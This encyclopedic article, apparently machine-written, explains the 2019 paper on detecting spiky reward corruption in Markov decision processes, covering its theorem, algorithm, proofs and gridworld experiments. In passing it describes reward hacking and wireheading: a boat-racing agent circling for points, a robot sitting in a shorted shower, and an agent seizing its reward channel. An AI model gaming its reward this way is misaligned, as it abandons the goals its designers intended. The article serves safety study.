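# Alok Singh and the detection of corrupted reward in reinforcement learning

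## Alok Singh, the 2019 paper and the problem of corrupted reward

Alok Singh co-wrote *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), a paper on AI safety, with Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski and David Lindner. It addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, a way of training software in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives numbers called rewards, and learns to choose actions that maximize their total. If a faulty sensor or a badly chosen scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, the agent learns to do the wrong thing, often very well. Singh and the other authors asked whether an agent could work out for itself which of its rewards were wrong, and described conditions under which it can.

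The paper grew out of the second AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams, often of people new to the field, work on a research question together. Singh's team was called "Corrupt Reward MDPs", and its four members are the paper's four authors. The team also produced a software package, safe-grid-agents, and presented the paper at the AI safety workshop of the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

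All four authors share equal credit, and the paper does not list their individual contributions, so readers cannot tell which ideas came from Singh. Singh's listed affiliation was the company Terrafuse, with a Berkeley email address. Lindner was at ETH Zürich, Mancuso was at a company called Dropout Labs, and Kisielewski was an independent researcher.

### Later writing under the same name

It is unclear whether Singh has written about AI safety since then. Someone named Alok Singh comments on LessWrong, a forum with a good deal of AI safety writing, and there is also a blog under that name. Both discuss nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that treats infinitely large and infinitely small quantities as ordinary numbers. One blog post, *A Field Guide to Nonstandard Definitions* (2026), restates textbook definitions in those terms. For instance, a function is continuous at a point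 if inputs infinitely close to that point give outputs infinitely close to its value there. The LessWrong comments cover similar material and some everyday topics.

The blog also lists a post called "Mechanistic Interpretability and Lean 4". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network carries out internally, and Lean 4 is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The post's title doesn't indicate a view on AI risk. A GitHub account named alok holds implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and tools for Lean 4, which fits both the blog and the paper's subject, but neither the field guide nor the account's front page mentions the 2019 paper. One person may well have worked on all of these, but the evidence is circumstantial, and no later safety writing can be confidently attributed to the paper's co-author.

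### Reinforcement learning and its two rewards

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function R assigns each state a number, here between 0 and 1. For a cleaning robot, each state might combine the robot's position in the house with the condition of the floors, and the reward might be high when the floors are clean.

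A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of states it visits while following a policy. In an ordinary MDP, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward along its trajectories, and the agent finds good policies by trying actions and keeping track of the rewards that follow.

In practice, the reward the designers intend (the true reward) can differ from the number the agent receives (the observed reward). Cleanliness is hard to measure, and the program or sensor that turns the state of a house into a number can produce the wrong one.

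The best-known example is an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016, expecting it to learn to race. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It got a high score this way but lost every race. The game awarded points as its rules prescribed, but the points were a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

In a second, hypothetical example, when a house robot steps into the shower, its reward sensor shorts out and reads the maximum. An agent that maximises observed reward will stay in the shower permanently.

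Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proposed treating the two cases as one problem, along with two others. One was wireheading, in which an intelligent agent takes over its own reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. In the other, an agent that infers the reward by watching a human supervisor may systematically misread what the supervisor does in some state and conclude that the state is much better than it is. Earlier work had mostly been about wireheading. The boat shows that a simple agent in a video game can have the same problem, although wireheading can sound like a worry for some distant and very capable machine.

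Reinforcement learning handles noise quite well, but an agent cannot correct corrupted reward by collecting more of the same data. If a sensor reads a little high on some visits and a little low on others, the errors cancel as the agent comes back, and the average settles on the true reward. The lagoon gives too much reward on every lap, so a thousand laps only give the agent a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

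### The corrupt reward MDP

To reason about the problem, Everitt and colleagues extended the MDP with one more ingredient. A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is an ordinary MDP, with its true reward function R, plus a corruption function that determines what the agent observes. Write K_s(r) for the number that the agent observes in state s when the true reward there is r. The observed reward is then

C(s) = K_s(R(s)).

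In the shower, K_s(r) = 1 for every r: whatever the true reward, the sensor reads 1. In a room where the sensor works, K_s(r) = r. A state is corrupt if C(s) and R(s) differ. (The letters vary between papers. Everitt and colleagues use C for the corruption function, while Mancuso and colleagues define a CRMDP directly by its true reward R and its observed reward C. The notation here follows the later paper. The choice makes no practical difference, because only the value of the corruption function at the actual true reward ever affects what the agent sees.)

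The model assumes for simplicity that rewards and their corruption depend only on the state, which can include the last action if it matters. Any corruption in a given state is therefore the same on every visit. The model also covers wireheading, by including states in which the agent has taken over its reward channel and the observed rewards are far from the true ones.

An algorithm that treats the rewards it receives as the true rewards solves an MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, but with C in place of R. It may solve that MDP perfectly, which for the boat means staying in the lagoon.

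So a measure of performance has to count true reward, even though the agent never sees it. The usual one is regret. Let G_t(μ, π) be the true reward that policy π can expect to collect in environment μ over t steps from a given starting state. The regret of π is the gap between that total and the best total any policy could reach:

Reg(μ, π) = max over π′ of G_t(μ, π′) − G_t(μ, π).

An agent that circles in the lagoon for the whole episode has a regret equal to everything a good racer would have earned, since its own true reward is about zero. (Everitt and colleagues put it at exactly zero in the shorter version of their paper, which they published at IJCAI in 2017.)

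The agent does not know which environment it is in. Formally, it is given a class of CRMDPs, which is a set of possible environments, and knows only that the real one is in the set. Worst-case regret is the largest regret a policy has in any environment in the class. This standard is demanding because it compares the policy with one chosen with knowledge of the environment from the start. But it corresponds fairly well to the safety question of whether an agent will do acceptably whatever form the corruption takes.

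### The No Free Lunch theorem

How low can worst-case regret go if the designers assume nothing about the corruption? Everitt and colleagues proved that it cannot go far below the regret of the worst policy there is. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every number of steps,

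worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × (the highest worst-case regret of any policy).

They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation. A policy, as they define it, can use everything the agent has seen so far, so the bound covers every learning algorithm. Even the best algorithm can at most halve the regret of a policy that does about as badly as possible.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Suppose a robot has 100 steps, can stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen, and observes a reward of 1 in both places. In the first world, the kitchen reward is correct but the shower has shorted the sensor, so the true rewards are 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower. In the mirror world, the shower reward is correct and the kitchen reading is faulty, so the true rewards are 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. The robot observes the same rewards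 in both worlds.

Suppose the agent spends 70 steps in the kitchen and 30 in the shower. It earns 70 in the first world and 30 in the mirror world. The best possible total is 100 in either, so its regrets are 30 and 70. Any other split moves regret from one world to the other and leaves the sum at 100. An even split gives a regret of 50 in each world, and no policy can guarantee less. The worst policy has a regret of 100, hence the factor of one half.

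The general argument has the same shape. Take any environment μ in the class, with true reward R and corruption function K. Its mirror image μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward is R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s), and its corruption function is K⁻_s(x) = K_s(1 − x). The class contains all reward and corruption functions, so it contains the mirror image too. (This is also why the rewards need to be evenly spaced: if r is a possible reward, 1 − r has to be one as well.) The observed reward in the mirror image is

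K⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = K_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = K_s(R(s)) = C(s),

the same as before. Nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the two environments, so any policy acts the same way in both and visits the same states with the same probabilities. The rest is bookkeeping:

1. At each step the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. Over t steps, a policy that collects G in μ therefore collects t − G in μ⁻.
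2. Let M be the highest total any policy can reach in μ, and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻, where it collects t − m.
3. The regret of π is M − G in μ. In the mirror image it is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m.
4. At least one of them is therefore (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is the regret of the worst policy in μ. If μ is the environment where this regret is largest, step 4 gives the theorem.

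The argument holds even with unlimited exploration. The robot can visit every state as often as it likes and learn the observed reward and the transitions perfectly, but it still has no way to choose between the shower and the cakes.

### Which assumption?

Everitt and colleagues say that the result is not surprising. If every corruption function is allowed, some invert the reward signal and others replace it with a constant, so observed reward has effectively no connection with true reward across the whole class. Nobody believes in the mirror world, because the people who built the house robot know that they did not build it to stand in the shower. But that knowledge is an assumption about the true reward and does not come from the reward signal. The theorem shows that the agent needs some assumption of this kind. It does not show which one, and not every natural candidate works.

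One candidate assumption is that observed reward never differs from true reward by more than a small amount. An agent that trusted its observations would then never go very wrong. But the assumption fails in the cases that motivate the subject, because the lagoon and the shower combine high observed reward with a true reward near zero.

Another assumption is that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues tried a version in which the designers guarantee that some states, such as the robot's home laboratory, are free of corruption, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also made the environment easy. The agent can never get stuck in a trap, it can stay in any state, and good states are plentiful. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least ½.

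They then looked at two idealised agents, each of which starts with a probability for every environment in the class and updates these probabilities with each observation. One maximises expected observed reward. The other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. For any q above 1, some classes meet all of these conditions and still make both agents do almost as badly as possible, even though the second agent's aim seems to be just what a designer would want. In these classes, the agents' average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

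The first agent fails in the same way as the boat. The second agent cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it typically settles on some value of the observed reward as the best sign of high true reward and goes to a state that shows that value. In some environment in the class, that state is corrupt. The result requires that the agent's starting probabilities lead it, in at least one environment, to rate one state strictly above all the others after seeing the reward of every state. This condition is weak, and an agent that never preferred one state to all the others would be of little use.

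So knowing that only a few states are corrupt does not help such an agent much if it cannot tell which ones. Everitt and colleagues went on to give the agent information about states other than the one it is in, and to add randomness to its choices so that it optimises less hard. Mancuso, Kisielewski, Lindner and Singh kept the ordinary reward signal and assumed instead that true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corrupt reward spikes relative to its surroundings.

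## How the method finds corrupt states

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward sensor reads about 0.3 on every tile of a hallway except one, where it reads 1. A person would suspect a fault at that tile because the readings around it are so different. Mancuso and colleagues based an algorithm on this reasoning, drawing on work about image classifiers that learn from wrong labels and on a proposal for making automated decisions fair.

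### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

An image classifier learns from labelled example images, and it can learn accurately even when many of the labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. Random errors fall on all ten digits about equally, so the right label stays slightly more common than any single wrong one, and with enough images that small margin is sufficient for the network to learn the right label.

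It also matters where the errors fall. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of the MNIST labels. The network reached almost 100% accuracy when they scattered the errors at random, but only about 80% when they concentrated the errors in groups of similar images. They found that a network tends to give an image the most common label among the training images that resemble it. A lone wrong label makes no difference, because the labels around it are right. But if an annotator marks every poodle as a cat, a new poodle's nearest neighbours all have the wrong label.

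Spiky corruption resembles the scattered errors, since each wrong reward stands out from the correct ones around it. But a reinforcement learning agent is much worse off than the classifier, because it chooses which states to visit and goes where the observed reward is highest. One isolated error can trap it permanently, as in the shower example.

Language models have the same problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier checks the model's answers and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics benchmark only from about 76% to 72%. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the verifier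 wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model solved 0.6% of the tasks, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

Some of the early optimism about wrong labels has also faded. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers from earlier research and found that at least 16% were right. A model trained only on the answers that really were wrong scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct answers.

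So a reinforcement learner can't assume that errors, even isolated ones, will average out. Finding them is safer, and the fairness proposal gives a precise way to compare a state with its neighbours.

### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted a rule against discrimination in decisions such as which credit cards to advertise to whom. Their rule is that similar people should get similar treatment. To make it exact, they assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is small when the people are alike in the respects that matter for the decision. A decision procedure M gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x) over the possible outcomes, and the rule requires

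D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With the simplest choice of D, if two people are at distance 0.1, their chances of seeing a given card can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mathematicians call a requirement of this form a Lipschitz condition.

Mancuso and colleagues put states in place of people and true rewards in place of decisions:

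|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Dwork and colleagues use the condition as a design requirement for a procedure, and a procedure that breaks it is unfair. In the corruption paper, the condition is an assumption about the true reward, so if two observed rewards break it, at least one of them is wrong.

If two states one step apart show rewards of 7 and 11, either could be corrupt. To decide between them, the algorithm compares each state with all the others.

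### Violations on the Corners grid

One of the paper's test environments, Corners, is a 5 by 5 grid with a goal in one corner. Rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 4, starting at the goal, so the goal is cell (0, 0). The true reward of a cell is 10 minus the larger of its row and column distances from the goal. Cell (1, 3), for instance, has a true reward of 7. Two corners, (0, 4) and (4, 0), have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. The distance between two cells is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them.

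The table gives the observed reward of each cell. The number in brackets is how many other cells it breaks the Lipschitz condition with.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 10 (0) | 9 (0) | 8 (1) | 7 (1) | 11 (8) |
| Row 1 | 9 (0) | 9 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Row 2 | 8 (1) | 8 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Row 3 | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 7 (0) | 6 (1) |
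| Row 4 | 11 (8) | 6 (1) | 6 (1) | 6 (1) | 6 (2) |

The corrupt corner at (0, 4) shows 11. The four cells below it in column 4 all show 6, a difference of 5, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they break the condition by 4, 3, 2 and 1. In column 3, the cells in rows 0, 1 and 2 show 7, a difference of 4, at distances of 1, 2 and 3, so they break it by 3, 2 and 1. Cell (0, 2) shows 8, a difference of 3 at distance 2, and breaks it by 1. All the remaining cells are far enough away. The goal, for example, differs from the corner by only 1 and is 4 steps from it. The corner therefore has 8 violations, with a total size of 17. The corner at (4, 0) has the same figures by symmetry, and the two corrupt corners don't conflict with each other because both show 11.

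A single step changes the larger of the two goal distances by at most 1, so the true rewards of cells k steps apart differ by at most k. Two non-corrupt cells therefore never conflict, and every violation in the table involves a corrupt corner. The non-corrupt cell with the most violations is (4, 4), which conflicts with both corners.

Mancuso and colleagues define two measures of Lipschitz violation, one for the count and one for the total size. For a state x and a set of states A, they are

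NLV(x, A) = the number of states y in A for which |C(x) − C(y)| > d(x, y)

TLV(x, A) = the sum, over all y in A, of max{0, |C(x) − C(y)| − d(x, y)}.

The preprint mistakenly has min instead of max in the second formula, which would mean the total could never be positive. The largest TLV of any non-corrupt cell in Corners is 4, at the cells directly next to a corrupt corner on the sides away from the goal.

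### When corruption counts as spiky

Write LV for whichever measure is in use, S for the set of all states and N for the set of non-corrupt states. A CRMDP is spiky if it meets three assumptions:

1. At least one state is non-corrupt, so N is not empty.
2. The true reward obeys the Lipschitz condition: |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y.
3. Every corrupt state stands out: LV(y, N) > LV(x, S) for every corrupt state y and every non-corrupt state x.

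The last of these conditions counts only a corrupt state's violations with non-corrupt states, but counts all of a non-corrupt state's violations, including those caused by a corrupt neighbour. Both choices make the condition harder to meet. In Corners the comparison is 8 to 2 by number of violations and 17 to 4 by their size, so the grid is spiky on either measure.

A single corrupt state stands out only if it conflicts with at least two non-corrupt states. If it conflicts with just one, both states have the same violation, so neither stands out. With two or more conflicts, the corrupt state has a higher count and a higher total than any state it conflicts with.

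With several corrupt states, the choice of measure can matter. For example, a corridor might have states at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 metres. The true reward is 0 everywhere, but the states at 1 and 9 metres show 5. The middle state is 4 metres from each of them, so it has two violations. Each corrupt state also has two, one with the middle state and one with its neighbour at the end of the corridor. Counting violations therefore gives a tie, and the corridor is not spiky by that measure. Adding up the sizes of the violations gives 5 for each corrupt state, 2 for the middle state and 4 for each end state, so by that measure the corridor is spiky. The results differ because the middle state only just breaks the condition, and a count doesn't include the size of a violation.

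The method can detect a wrong reward even when it is within the normal range. If the corrupt corners showed 10, the same as the goal, each would still have 5 violations and no other cell would have more than 1. If they showed 8, each would conflict with just one neighbour and would not meet the definition.

### The algorithm

The algorithm takes the observed reward of every state and the distances between them, and returns a list of corrupt states. It works as follows:

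1. Compute LV(s, S) for every state s, and sort the states from the highest violation to the lowest. Start with an empty list of corrupt states.
2. Take the next state in the order and compute its violation again, this time only against the states that are not on the list.
3. If the result is zero, stop and return the list.
4. Otherwise, add the state to the list and go back to step 2.

The method sorts the states only once. After each removal, it rechecks only the next state in the sorted order, even though the removal may have changed the violations of many others.

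When the algorithm ranks the cells in Corners by number of violations, the two corrupt corners come first with 8 each, followed by (4, 4) with 2. The algorithm rechecks the first corner against all the cells, gets 8 and adds it to the list. The other corner never conflicted with the first, so it still has 8 violations against the remaining cells and is added too. Cell (4, 4) conflicted only with those two corners, so its count is now zero and the algorithm stops with exactly the two corrupt cells on the list. If the algorithm ranks cells by the total size of their violations instead, the third cell is one of those with a total of 4, which also drops to zero.

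Without the recheck, the algorithm would have no natural stopping point. Fifteen non-corrupt cells have at least one violation at the start, so a rule that removed every cell with a violation would discard them along with the corners.

### Why it finds exactly the corrupt states

Mancuso and colleagues proved (their Proposition 1) that in any spiky CRMDP the algorithm returns all the corrupt states and no others. The proof uses the fact that a state's violation against a set can't go up when the set gets smaller, because both measures are sums of nonnegative contributions.

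1. In the sorted order, every corrupt state comes before every non-corrupt one. Let y be corrupt and x non-corrupt. Then LV(y, S) ≥ LV(y, N), because N is part of S, and LV(y, N) > LV(x, S), because corrupt states stand out.
2. The algorithm doesn't stop while a corrupt state is left. The next state y in the order is then corrupt, and the algorithm has not yet removed any non-corrupt state. The states it compares y with therefore include all of N, so the violation is at least LV(y, N). That is greater than LV(x, S) for any non-corrupt x, and hence greater than zero. This step needs at least one such x to exist.
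3. Once all the corrupt states are on the list, the algorithm stops. The states left are exactly those in N, where observed reward equals true reward. True reward obeys the Lipschitz condition, so the next state has a violation of zero.

Step 2 is why the method assumes that at least one state is not corrupt. If every state were corrupt, there would be no non-corrupt states for them to stand out from, and the third assumption would hold automatically. The algorithm would then give a wrong answer, because the last state left would have nothing to conflict with and the algorithm would never list it as corrupt.

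The proof never uses the true rewards of the corrupt states. It applies the Lipschitz condition only to pairs of non-corrupt states, although the definition requires it for all pairs.

The result also shows how the assumptions avoid the No Free Lunch theorem, which relied on pairs of environments with the same observed rewards and opposite true ones. The algorithm uses only observed rewards and distances, so it returns the same list of corrupt states for any two spiky environments that match on both. Since the list is correct for each environment, the two must have the same corrupt states. In a mirror image of Corners, with the true reward lowest at the goal, nearly every observed reward would be wrong. Most of the wrong rewards would still fit smoothly with their neighbours, which violates the assumption that corrupt states stand out, so the mirror image isn't spiky. Assuming only that the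 true reward is smooth would not exclude it, because a smooth reward turned upside down is just as smooth.

### Choosing the distance

The Lipschitz condition here compares a difference in reward directly with a distance. Mathematicians usually include a constant, as in |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y), but Mancuso and colleagues leave it out because the designer can build it into d. Rescaling the rewards therefore requires rescaling the distances by the same factor.

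Suppose the rewards in Corners were rescaled but the distances stayed the same. Dividing every reward by 11 would bring them all into the range from 0 to 1. The largest difference between any two cells would then be 5/11, which is less than a single step, so no pair would break the condition, and the algorithm would stop at once and report no corruption. Multiplying the rewards by 10 would instead make good cells conflict with each other, because the goal would show 100 and the cell next to it 90, a difference of 10 at distance 1. If the distances are scaled by the same factor as the rewards, every count stays the same, and every total is multiplied by that factor, which preserves their order.

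Choosing a distance therefore means assuming how fast the true reward can change from one state to another, and the designer has to get this roughly right. On a grid, counting steps is a natural choice. Dwork and colleagues, who need a distance between people, say that one of the most challenging parts of their framework is justifying the assumption that a suitable one is available. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one for public discussion.

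The problem is still open for robots. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with rewards from a model that scores how well a camera image matches a written description of the goal. Because these scores are often erratic, the team trained the model with a penalty for rewards that change out of proportion to the state. They divided rewards and states by their averages over a short period so that the choice of units would not matter. In MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car climbing out of a valley, a standard measure of the gap between the model's reward and the true one fell from 0.31 to 0.23. They used the ordinary straight-line distance between states, mainly because it is simple. For their simulated robot arm and robot hand, they dropped the distance-based penalty and used symmetries instead, training the model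 to give the same reward to rotated versions of a scene.

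## How an agent learns once corrupt states are known

Once the algorithm has listed the corrupt states, the agent can ignore their rewards, but it still needs values to use in their place. The best route may run through a corrupt state, so instead of having the agent avoid these states, Mancuso and colleagues reuse the Lipschitz condition to work out what their true rewards could be.

### Bounds on a hidden reward

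If a non-corrupt state has a reward of 7 and a corrupt state is one step away, the corrupt state's true reward must lie between 6 and 8. Every non-corrupt state gives a range like this, and the true reward has to lie in all of them. The lower and upper Lipschitz bounds are the ends of the range that remains. With N again standing for the set of non-corrupt states, they are

L(x) = the maximum, over all y in N, of R(y) − d(x, y)

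U(x) = the minimum, over all y in N, of R(y) + d(x, y).

The agent can compute both, because observed and true reward are the same in N. In the Corners grid, these are some of the ranges for the corrupt corner at (0, 4):

| Non-corrupt cell | Reward | Distance from the corner | Range for the corner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 7 | 1 | 6 to 8 |
| (1, 4) | 6 | 1 | 5 to 7 |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 2 | 6 to 10 |
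| (0, 0), the goal | 10 | 4 | 6 to 14 |

The other cells don't narrow the range further, so the lower bound is 6 and the upper bound is 7. The true reward is 6. The calculation doesn't use the 11 that the agent observes in the corner.

For a non-corrupt state, both bounds equal the state's own reward, since its distance from itself is 0. For a corrupt state, the gap between the bounds is at most twice the distance to the nearest non-corrupt state, so the bounds are tight when a non-corrupt state is close by.

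### Trusting the upper bound

An optimistic agent could assume that every corrupt state is as good as possible, and learn from the upper bound U instead of the observed reward. Proposition 2 in the paper bounds this agent's regret. To derive a bound of this kind, let π* be a policy that is best for the true reward R and π_U one that is best for U, and let G_R and G_U be a policy's expected total reward under R and U.

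1. True reward never exceeds the upper bound, so G_R(π*) ≤ G_U(π*).
2. No policy does better than π_U on the upper bound, so G_U(π*) ≤ G_U(π_U).
3. The regret of π_U is G_R(π*) − G_R(π_U), which is therefore at most G_U(π_U) − G_R(π_U).

The last expression is the amount by which the agent overestimates its total. The agent makes no error in non-corrupt states, and its error in a corrupt state s is at most U(s) − L(s). So the regret is at most the sum of these gaps over the agent's steps in corrupt states. In Corners, the upper bound of 7 is too low to draw the agent away from the goal, so it never enters a corrupt corner and its regret is zero.

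Mancuso and colleagues admit that the regret limit can be too large to be useful. Suppose the non-corrupt states nearest to a corrupt state are at distance 5 and all have a reward of 5. The bounds on the corrupt state's true reward could then be 0 and 10. If true rewards run from 0 to 10, these bounds rule out nothing, and an agent that stays in that state for 100 steps has a regret limit of 1,000, the most any policy could earn in that time.

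They suggest using the limit to choose questions for a supervisor. It is most useful to ask about a state that has a large gap and that the agent visits often, and the answer may also narrow the bounds of neighbouring states. The team's code package, *safe grid agents*, includes a framework for agents that learn partly from a supervisor. Each agent must have one method for querying a stronger agent and another for learning the probability that a state is corrupt.

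### Trusting the lower bound

The cautious alternative is to assume that every corrupt state is as bad as it can be. This gives a much better guarantee if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. In that case, any policy that is optimal for the lower bound L is also optimal for the true reward (Proposition 3).

To prove it, let π* be the optimal policy that avoids corrupt states, let π_L be a policy that is best for the lower bound, and write G_L for the expected total when the reward is L.

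1. The lower bound never exceeds the true reward, so G_R(π_L) ≥ G_L(π_L).
2. No policy does better than π_L on the lower bound, so G_L(π_L) ≥ G_L(π*).
3. π* visits only non-corrupt states, where the lower bound equals the true reward, so G_L(π*) = G_R(π*).

Together these give G_R(π_L) ≥ G_R(π*). Since π* is optimal, π_L can't do better than π*, so the two totals are equal and π_L is optimal too.

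The upper bound doesn't have this property. Suppose an agent can stay either in a good state with a reward of 8 or in a corrupt state whose true reward is 6, with known bounds of 5 and 9. The optimistic agent chooses the corrupt state because the upper bound of 9 exceeds 8, and it loses 2 on every step. The cautious agent uses the lower bound of 5, so it stays in the good state.

The proof would work for any number that doesn't exceed the true reward, so the designers could give every corrupt state a reward of −100 and get the same guarantee. The choice of number matters when the condition fails. If the only way to the goal is through a corrupt doorway, an agent that gives the doorway −100 may never go through, while an agent that uses a lower bound of 5 for a true reward of 6 will probably accept the small apparent loss. In general, the proof without step 3 shows that the cautious agent's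 regret is at most the expected sum of R(s) − L(s) over the corrupt states that the best policy visits.

This matters most in environments with some randomness, where the condition of Proposition 3 is hard to meet because a policy avoids a state only if it has no chance of reaching it. Suppose a robot in Corners slips on one move in ten and goes in a random direction. Every policy then has some chance of reaching a corrupt corner, so no optimal policy avoids both corners and the proposition no longer applies. The actual damage may be slight, because each corrupt state adds to the regret limit only in proportion to how often the best policy ends up there. In Corners the damage is zero, since the lower bound in the corners equals the true reward.

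### Learning from one trajectory at a time

So far the agent has needed the observed reward of every state. A learning agent starts without this information, and in a large environment it will never visit most states. Algorithm 2 in the paper therefore looks for corruption in each trajectory as the agent learns:

1. Follow the current policy for one episode and record the states and observed rewards.
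2. Run the detection algorithm on the states in that trajectory.
3. Replace the reward of each state on the resulting list with its lower Lipschitz bound.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and go back to step 1.

The last step can use any common learning algorithm, because the corrections affect only the rewards that it receives.

If the agent computes a bound from a single trajectory, it has fewer non-corrupt states to use, so the bound may be lower than the bound for the whole environment. The argument for Proposition 3 still holds, because the corrected total on every trajectory is no higher than the true total, and the two are equal if the trajectory contains no corrupt states. But the proposition is about optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that the learning algorithm will find one.

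Detection on a trajectory also needs a stronger version of the assumption that corrupt states stand out. The paper calls it assumption 3′. A corrupt state must now stand out among the states on each trajectory, and not just once among all the states in the environment. If T is the set of states on a trajectory, then for every corrupt state y and every non-corrupt state x in T,

LV(y, N ∩ T) > LV(x, T).

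A corrupt state with eight conflicts in the whole grid may have only one on a particular trajectory. If the agent started at (0, 3) in Corners, stepped into the corrupt corner and stayed there, the trajectory would contain just those two states, and neither would stand out.

This can't happen if the agent starts in the opposite corner, (4, 4). If it walks straight up column 4 to the corrupt corner and stays there until it has made eight moves, its trajectory contains five different cells, four with a reward of 6 and the corner with 11. The corner conflicts with all four, and the violations add up to 10. Each of the others conflicts only with the corner, by at most 4, so Assumption 3′ holds on either measure. It also holds on other routes, because the last two cells before the corner always conflict with it and the agent can't reach both corrupt corners in eight moves.

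This count includes each cell once, but a program might naturally store a trajectory as one entry per visit. The agent in this example spends five entries in the corner, so each good cell would then have five violations, while each corner entry would still have four. The algorithm would list all four good cells as corrupt and then stop without listing any corner entries, because they would have nothing left to conflict with. The correction would make things worse, since the cell next to the corner would get a new reward of 11 − 1 = 10. Adding up the sizes of the violations doesn't help either, because that cell would have a total of 20 and each corner entry only 10. So the method needs to remove repeat visits before it looks for corruption.

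### The Corners experiment

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Mancuso and colleagues compared the detecting agent with two baselines, one trained on the observed reward and one on the true reward. The second baseline shows how well an agent could do without corruption.

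The experiments used two small gridworlds, Corners and OnTheWay. Their code relies on *safe grid gym*, a package by Lindner that gives a set of DeepMind's safety test environments a common programming interface and adds some toy environments.

In Corners, ordinary PPO trained on the observed reward reached an observed return of 73 but a true return of only 48. (The return is the total reward over an episode.) The detecting agent reached a true return of 64. These numbers are what one would expect if the agent starts at (4, 4), makes eight moves and collects a reward after each:

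| Route | Reward after each move | Return |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal, true reward | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 64 |
| To a corrupt corner, observed reward | 6, 6, 6, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 73 |
| To a corrupt corner, true reward | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 48 |

The route to the goal zigzags along the diagonal. Getting one row and one column closer takes two moves, so the true reward can rise only on every second move. The highest possible true return is therefore 64, which the detecting agent achieved.

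Ordinary PPO also maximized the reward it was given, reaching 73, the highest possible observed return. But doing so gave it a true return of 48, the lowest possible in eight moves, because no cell has a true reward below 6.

### The OnTheWay experiment

Corners meets the condition of Proposition 3, since the best routes to the goal don't go near the corrupt corners. OnTheWay is meant to be harder. Its two corrupt cells are inside the grid, between the start and the goal, and by the usual reward rule each should have a true reward of 8. The inner cells with that reward are (2, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Every route with a true return of 64 goes through (2, 2) and then one of the other two, so whichever two of the three are corrupt, every optimal route passes through a corrupt cell.

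The detecting agent still reached a true return of 64, and Mancuso and colleagues take this as a sign that their assumptions can be relaxed. However, their numbers for OnTheWay are inconsistent. The paper's grid gives the two corrupt cells a true reward of 6, not 8, so no agent could reach a true return of 64 in eight moves, because every route that would otherwise do so passes through a corrupt cell and loses at least 2. If the 6 is a mistake and the true reward is 8, an agent can reach 64, but only by passing through a cell with an observed reward of 11. Its observed return would then be at least 67, but the paper reports 64.

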